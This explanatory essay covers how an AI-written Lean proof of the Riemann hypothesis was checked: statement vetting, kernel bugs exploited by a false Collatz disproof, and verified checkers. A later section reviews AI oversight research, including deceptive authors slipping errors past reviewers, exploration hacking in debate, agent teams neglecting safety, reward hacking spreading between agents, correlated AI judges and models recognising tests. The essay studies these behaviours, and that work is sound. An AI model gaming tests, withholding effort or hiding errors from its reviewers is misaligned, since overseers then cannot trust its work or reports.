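Buzzard illustrates this question with a one-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The line looks right and compiles, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

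This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier are more dangerous. Suppose the author restricts a, b and c to positive numbers but accidentally adds the condition that c is no larger than a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ is always larger than cⁿ, and Lean would accept a very short proof of something labelled Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that when Claude formalised the real theorem, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. A mistake in that line would have been the hardest for Lean to detect.

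Mathlib already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody had to write a new one. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then s has real part 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Excluding 1 ensures that this assigned value cannot affect the hypothesis.

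The statement is right only if Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. One way to test a definition is to use it to prove a result that does not involve it. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which implies that infinitely many primes end in 7. Maier describes a similar test of the Riemann result. Volunteers combined it with an earlier formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, which is known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Under this inequality, the divisors of any number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × log log n. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,880. The inequality does not involve the zeta function, so the volunteers probably could not have derived it from a badly wrong definition.

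Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with the release, not from Mathlib, so people had to read them afresh. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. They would be false with "greater than or equal to", because some L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0. Rubinstein published an explanation of why all five theorems mean what they should.

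Statements can be much longer than this. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions in an AI-written library called Tau Ceti, because Mathlib does not yet define most of the 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

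This is evidence against only one kind of mistake. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But a definition loose enough to cover extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof. To find that kind of mistake, somebody has to read the definitions or prove further facts about each group, such as its size.

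### Does the code compile?

Someone with a large enough computer has to run Lean on the files. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not make any claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He compiles AI-written code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because in theory such code could delete his files.

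Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the Riemann files took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, so few people could repeat this step on a laptop. But by the time of the certificate, dozens of people had compiled the files, and all got the same exported proof. Maier adds that volunteers repeated the build in a sandbox without network access and got the same result.

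Lean compiles files that contain "sorry" or assume new axioms, so a successful compilation does not show that a proof is complete. Sutherland therefore had Lean list every axiom that the five main theorems depend on, and the list contained only Lean's three standard ones. He also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, because someone could have changed the meaning of the theorem by altering a definition in a private copy of Mathlib.

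### Does it prove that statement?

A theorem can be named "Riemann hypothesis" but state something else. Its author might have redefined a term thousands of files earlier, by accident or on purpose, and nobody was going to find the change by reading 17 million lines.

Community members dealt with this by writing a short challenge file that imports only Mathlib, states the theorems, and puts "sorry" where the proofs should be. A program then confirms that the theorems in Alpöge's files have exactly the same statements, including the definitions they depend on. Someone who trusts Mathlib can read the challenge file and ignore everything else.

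Two tools, Comparator and con-leche, made this comparison and got the same result. The statements take up only about twenty lines, but con-leche's run covered 51,692 definitions and theorems on the challenge side, most of them from the parts of Mathlib that give those lines their meaning.

The tools compared exported copies of the Lean files, because Lean files can run programs while they compile and a malicious file could interfere with the check. An export is only a list of definitions, statements and proof terms, so it runs no code when a checker reads it. The export of the Riemann proof is 62 gigabytes.

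### Does it rely on a kernel bug?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Two proof checkers, Lean's kernel and nanoda, accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Starting from 6, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

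In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. A fix for nanoda already existed, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the bug report. Lean4lean had the kernel's bug too, because its author had copied the relevant part from the official design. It would have been no use as a third checker, much like an extra referee with the same training and the same blind spot.

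Two unrelated bugs will rarely let the same honest mistake through, but an author who looks for bugs can write a proof that exploits both. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda. Breitner (2026) wrote in *Riemann con leche* in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to.

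Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher lesson from the affair in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Lean stores a complete record of every proof so that other programs can check it, and these records use a lot of memory. Paulson compared this to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that the spare doesn't work either when the first car breaks down.

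He would prefer a smaller kernel than Lean's, which has built-in rules for defining complicated kinds of data. In Isabelle and HOL Light, people derive these rules outside the kernel from a few simple principles, so a mistake in the derivation cannot make a false theorem pass.

Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave some evidence on the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped search Lean's kernel with an AI system specialised in security and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. This comes close to the example Paulson could not think of, although it came from a deliberate search rather than an attempt to prove a theorem, and it does not answer his argument for a smaller kernel.

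*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes two checkers that Lean's developers added in October, which come with proofs of their own reliability. Claude wrote the earlier one, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, one can interpret them all as true statements about sets. No contradiction is true of sets, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of a contradiction.

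This guarantee holds only if set theory is consistent, which mathematicians generally take for granted. Lean's official kernel checked the guarantee, so a bug there could in principle have let a faulty one through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program might also have a bug. To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a programming language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

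The new checkers address Paulson's doubts about reliability better than his complaint about weight. Con-leche checked the Riemann export in three and a quarter minutes on 64 processor threads, but needed about 50 gigabytes of memory. De Moura concedes that the current approach will not work for the largest planned libraries.

The extra checkers were especially valuable in November because a clean compilation was weaker evidence than usual. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had shown in September that another bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Maier adds that some of Alpöge's code skips Lean's usual preliminary checks and relies on the kernel alone. But a false proof would also have had to pass nanoda, con-leche and con-ron, and Sutherland put the chance that anything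 was fishy at "approximately zero".

### What people still had to do

Most of the people who checked the proof did not need to know any number theory. Alpöge's argument draws on so many areas that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it contained basically everything the subject had produced in 50 years. No group of referees could have covered all that in a day. Number theorists had already done the part that required their expertise by vetting Mathlib's definitions before there was a proof to check.

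The rest depended mainly on computers and software, but it still required judgment. In Sutherland's log, lean4lean stopped before finishing five files because their calculations exceeded its default step limit. He raised the limit, and all five passed. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron could not check the proof because they did not support one type of definition in it. Sutherland recorded this as "declined", not as a rejection, and used a newer copy of con-leche. An organiser who counted only passes and failures could have wrongly announced that several checkers had found the proof faulty.

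People also had to decide how much agreement was enough. The communities were satisfied on 21 November, while Buzzard wanted to see one more run. Both positions were reasonable, and waiting took little effort, since the remaining runs needed only computer time.

### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show how a valid formal proof can accompany a faulty written one. They start with a school algebra problem, which is to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a wrong proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but this product equals −1.

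They then asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, but the written proof was still wrong.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives (rates of change) of one function in terms of the derivatives of a second. The bound requires four more derivatives of the second function than it controls of the first. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires five more, so it is weaker and does not prove the lemma. The Lean code also proves a different bound on the effect of pressure from the one in the paper, using a different method.

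Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the mismatches arise because an AI system given this task revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that process rewards staying close to the paper. If the paper contains an error, the system can get its code accepted only by departing from the paper.

A formal proof that follows a paper step by step is good evidence for the steps they share, so Bastounis and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that a valid formal proof is no evidence about whether the written one is correct. But somebody has to compare the two to find those steps, and they found this delicate and slow to do by hand. AI may help here as well. When they asked ChatGPT about each of the two passages, it described the mismatch in under four minutes.

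They also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities can be harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop (the halting problem). Their argument concerns the hardest possible texts, so we can infer little from it about how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

### The objection that nobody understands the proof

When the communities certified the Riemann proof, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

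De Toffoli and Duede want proofs that experts can understand and check without trusting the author. They admit that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and that formal proofs provide certainty more directly. But they suggest that the large number of AI-written formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider whether certainty was ever all they wanted from a proof.

The Riemann proof requires less trust than this objection implies. Sutherland published instructions for repeating the con-leche check, and anyone with a large enough computer can follow them without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or Sutherland. Very few people could have checked Wiles's proof themselves, and it would have taken them months. But someone who repeats the con-leche check learns only that the theorem is true, and has to trust software that few of the people running it could examine.

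Hales, who spent more than a decade on the Kepler conjecture, takes the other side. He writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". The certificate provides both. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and many of them became theorems on 21 November without anyone having to understand why the hypothesis is true. Others still depend on versions of the hypothesis for wider families of functions, which Alpöge has not proved.

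In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) treats understanding as work that comes after a proof. He ranked three results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last. In a lecture that summer, which McBurnett also quotes, he had argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and improving proofs, and that a theorem should eventually be "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

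The Riemann proof began to get shorter almost immediately. Jay reports that volunteers found the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of the code, while the rest built the tools for it. Automated pruning could remove only about 8 per cent, and the pruned version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the whole proof. One edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and a more readable one has about 300,000. Jay estimates that, at the original ratio of lines to pages, the shorter edition would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics.

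Sernau's version proves the same five statements, so checkers could reuse the challenge file without vetting the definitions again. Rubinstein reports that Comparator and all six available kernels accepted the shorter edition after a five-hour run.

A shorter proof may still be hard to understand. On 22 November Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft explanation for the zeta function, written with three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses. It proves none of the thirteen outright, and Rubinstein calls it a work in progress. The mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues describe could arise here too. An error in the draft would not cast doubt on the theorem, but Lean's check of the theorem does not show that the draft explains it correctly.

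## When the author may deceive and the checkers are AI systems

Several programs had checked every step of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to trust Claude to accept it. Most of what AI systems write has no such check, so overseers have to rely on readers, as mathematicians did before proof assistants. But the author may have been trained to get past those readers, who may also be AI systems, and the questions they judge often have no agreed standard of proof.

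### Honest errors and errors that survive training

Wiles, Babai and Chen wanted to know whether their proofs were right, and they conceded when readers found errors. An author who only wants to get past the readers may instead try to deceive them. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving gave the example of Robert Moses, an official who drafted bills for New York State and hid clauses in them that gave him power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. Irving thought the trick would have failed if an equally skilled opponent had been there to point them out, and debate is meant to supply such an opponent.

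An AI system can produce well-hidden errors without intending to. If a reviewer catches each flawed argument 90 per cent of the time and a system tries ten different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65 per cent. When one does, training rewards the system for writing more like it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls this optimisation pressure, which concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Detection rates from studies of ordinary mistakes therefore probably overstate how well the same reviewers would do against a system trained this way.

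AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that tests whether a model is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). The agent names the test file "scheming_test.py", so the model can tell that it is being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't make this mistake, so a reviewer might not check for it.

### What a safety case for debate has to assume

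A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 UK AISI sketched one for a system trained by debate to do AI research inside a company. The system would spend perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, working on jobs that take people a week or two. It would send back something like a research paper, and then the developers would reset the datacentre. To make the safety case, the developers would have to defend four claims.

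1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by playing differently.
2. At that equilibrium, the system is wrong at most a small fraction ε of the time.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

A deceptive system could undermine the first claim by never trying a strategy it does not want training to reinforce. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument from people. This is called exploration hacking, and UK AISI does not yet know how to rule it out. One of its ideas is to keep training one debater while the other's strategy stays fixed. The fixed debater was probably not holding back if its reward hardly falls.

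The second claim requires human judgments that reliably reward correct answers and a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. The protocol UK AISI had in mind, prover-estimator debate, does this only for stable arguments.

The fourth claim depends on the stakes being low. If ε is 1 per cent and the system takes 10,000 actions, about 100 of them will be wrong. That is acceptable if serious harm would take thousands of wrong actions, whereas a single wrong step can invalidate a proof.

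As an extra check, the system debates the finished research paper several times, and people use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently had a 50% chance of exposing a false paper, about one in 1,000 false papers would pass ten debates. But debates between copies of the same model, before the same judge, are unlikely to be independent.

UK AISI did not think the sketch could yet support a strong safety argument. A year later, Bowkis and colleagues at the same institute made two criticisms of debate and similar methods. These methods assume that a person can judge each subquestion correctly, but in research some subquestions will still divide experts. They also combine the answers like steps in a deduction, but the evidence for safety consists of probabilities that could all be wrong for the same reason. Irving, a co-author of the criticism, also told 80,000 Hours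 that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, while people can argue for hours.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team were copies of the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how far to sacrifice each goal.

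With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a model's results on one task were a poor guide to how a team of its copies would do on another.

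In the sepsis task, each programmer was responsible for one part, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real records. Even when an agent saw the program miss sick patients, the team was less likely to try to fix it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agents' advantage, though the link was much weaker for the recommender. Similarly, the classification of finite simple groups stayed incomplete because no reader of a finished part was responsible for the missing one.

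Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everyone. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write out the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. The study tested only Claude models, and it measured which goal the teams sacrificed, not how well they found errors in an argument. But its results suggest someone who divides a long argument among AI checkers should also make one of them responsible for how the parts fit together.

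### Cheating that spreads between agents

The volunteers who checked Deolalikar's draft learned from one another's comments. AI agents can learn from one another too, including how to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The rules forbade writing code specially to pass a test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

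In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then varied what the agents saw. The figures below come from three experiments with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
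|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96 per cent |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68 per cent |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34 per cent |
| A cheat marked as accepted, and a warning from an honest agent | 82 per cent |
| A cheat with no label, and the same warning | 20 per cent |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could see how to pass the faulty test. Warnings worked much better before anyone had accepted the cheat. In another experiment, where the cheat was not labeled, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

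Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. According to Bowkis and colleagues, the earlier Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time when a coding task was impossible. An overseer would have to repeat such tests for each new model.

The agents in these experiments were doing the work, not checking it, but an AI checker that can see other checkers' approvals may treat them as permission in the same way. This is another reason to collect the checkers' reports separately. Vaid also recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

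### How much ten AI judges are worth

Separate reports add little if the checkers make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) tested ten AI judges, made from five openly available models with two kinds of prompt each. The judges chose the better of two answers on questions with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together.

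If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) judges who err independently. For the ten judges, with ρ = 0.21, this is about 3.5. By the same formula, even a thousand judges with this correlation would provide less evidence than five independent ones.

Leading models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. Three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also combined leading models with weaker ones in a panel of eleven, which was equivalent to about 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly below the 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone. An organiser who chose judges only for their variety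 could therefore end up with a less accurate panel.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety may help so little. If two checkers each accept a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is 20 per cent, both accept 4 per cent of false claims when their errors are independent and 9.8 per cent when the correlation is 0.36. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the 9.8 per cent only to 8.2 per cent, whereas halving each checker's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2 per cent.

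Gorbett and colleagues measured these two correlations, which are averages within and between model families, using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced shared errors by about one percentage point with that method but slightly increased them with another.

They also devised a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, if two checkers both say that 61 is smaller than 72, and both also say that it is larger, they have certainly made an error in common. Counting such cases gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, whereas capture-recapture gives only an estimate. But two checkers that both get the comparison backwards will pass this test, because each checker's answers are consistent with each other.

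Even checkers with different designs may not be independent of each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge. Some of these may not be errors, because the human graders may have followed conventions that nobody had told the judges about.

The people who checked Deolalikar's draft had spent years on different subjects, so they had different blind spots. They could also gain reputation by objecting. Chen, for example, thanked Wu and Vidick by name for finding his error. A foolish public objection, on the other hand, would have been embarrassing. Fear of embarrassment can be too strong, and mathematicians hesitated for years to say they were stuck on Mochizuki's Corollary 3.12. AI checkers have an incentive to object correctly only if their training gives them one. In the debate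 experiments, critics trained to win sometimes invented faults. Developers would therefore have to penalise false objections, which requires a way to identify them.

### Taking apart a claim that a safety method works

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed training methods to reduce faults such as deception and flattery. The methods improved scores on safety benchmarks without making the models less capable. The best method also did well in an audit based on longer conversations, worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and beat ideas from experienced researchers.

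If a developer argued from results like these that a much more capable model would be safe to release, a program could check only part of the argument.

| Step in the argument | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The method closed 75 per cent of the gap between the old score and a perfect one | A program can rerun the tests and the arithmetic |
| The comparison was fair, and no test questions leaked into training | A program can find exact copies, and engineers and statisticians can look for subtler problems |
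| The benchmark measures deception | Specialists can judge this but may disagree |
| The model was not behaving well only because it recognised the test | Specialists can look for signs of this, but cannot yet rule it out |
| The method will still work on a much more capable model | People have to judge how far the evidence extends |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | People have to decide, including some outside the company |

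Someone could write the argument in Lean by assuming, for example, that a model with a certain benchmark score deceives people less than once in a million conversations. The kernel would check what follows from that assumption, but not whether the assumption is true. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, says that designing such measures is often the hardest part of experimental safety research, and he expects AI agents to be able to run the experiments well before they can design the measures.

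The argument can also fail when every piece of evidence is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming. Suppose the developer starts with even odds, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten results depend on one doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which leaves the chance of scheming at about one in three. Ten reviewers who each check one paper would probably miss this structural flaw.

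### Irving's warning about optimism

Bowkis, Irving and their colleagues conclude that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly overoptimistic safety assessment even if none of them is scheming. In most fields, later work corrects such mistakes. Mathematicians, for example, often discover an error when they try to use a theorem, and the error has usually done little harm by then. But a developer might not discover that a powerful system is unsafe until after releasing it.

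Irving contrasts this with efforts to make AI more capable, where a mistake usually produces a weak model that developers notice and fix. He told 80,000 Hours about a version of the Go program AlphaGo that looked superhuman when it played copies of itself, then lost badly to a person. Its developers changed the training, and it then beat that person.

Others expect good behaviour to carry over to stronger systems. Irving says Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, argued that it would when the two worked together at OpenAI in about 2018. Irving is more doubtful, partly because of an early DeepMind model called Sparrow. It had learned to avoid racist statements when answering questions, but after the team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. He accepts that stronger models may generalise better but does not think developers should count on it.

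In an August 2026 debate transcribed by gustaf (*Transcript*, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that current human institutions could not align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

### Formal guarantees outside mathematics

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI want to replace much of this judgment with proof. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is correct, the system meets the specification. Proof assistants already check proofs in mathematics. Critics say the world model and the specification are the hard part.

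The sepsis task has both difficulties. One could prove that a program treats every patient whose record meets certain conditions, but proving that it will catch 95 per cent of future cases also requires knowing how sepsis will show up in those patients' records. The agents had only 400 past records to learn from.

No program could meet the specification. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 to catch 95 per cent of them. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient, above the $1,000 limit. A proof assistant could confirm that the two goals conflict, but people would have to decide how much to spend to avoid missing a case.

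Specifying everything that people want from a very powerful system would be far harder. When 80,000 Hours asked Irving whether successful research would let people write down a superintelligence's utility function, a precise ranking of outcomes, he replied, "Oh, no." He did not expect that kind of precision until it was too late, and he hoped developers would not need it.

Proponents can answer that a useful specification need not cover everything people value. To guarantee that a controller keeps the pressure in a chemical tank below a limit, engineers need a model of the tank and its valves, not a theory of human welfare. This approach works for systems that affect the world in a few well-understood ways, but it is much less promising for a general assistant, whose effects depend on what people do after reading its answers.

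Irving still wants more proofs about simplified mathematical models of how AI systems learn and supervise one another. AI could do much of this work, because a program can check the proofs. A proof that an oversight method fails even in a simple model would give developers a warning before they relied on the method. If the method worked in the model, they would still have to judge whether real training is similar enough.
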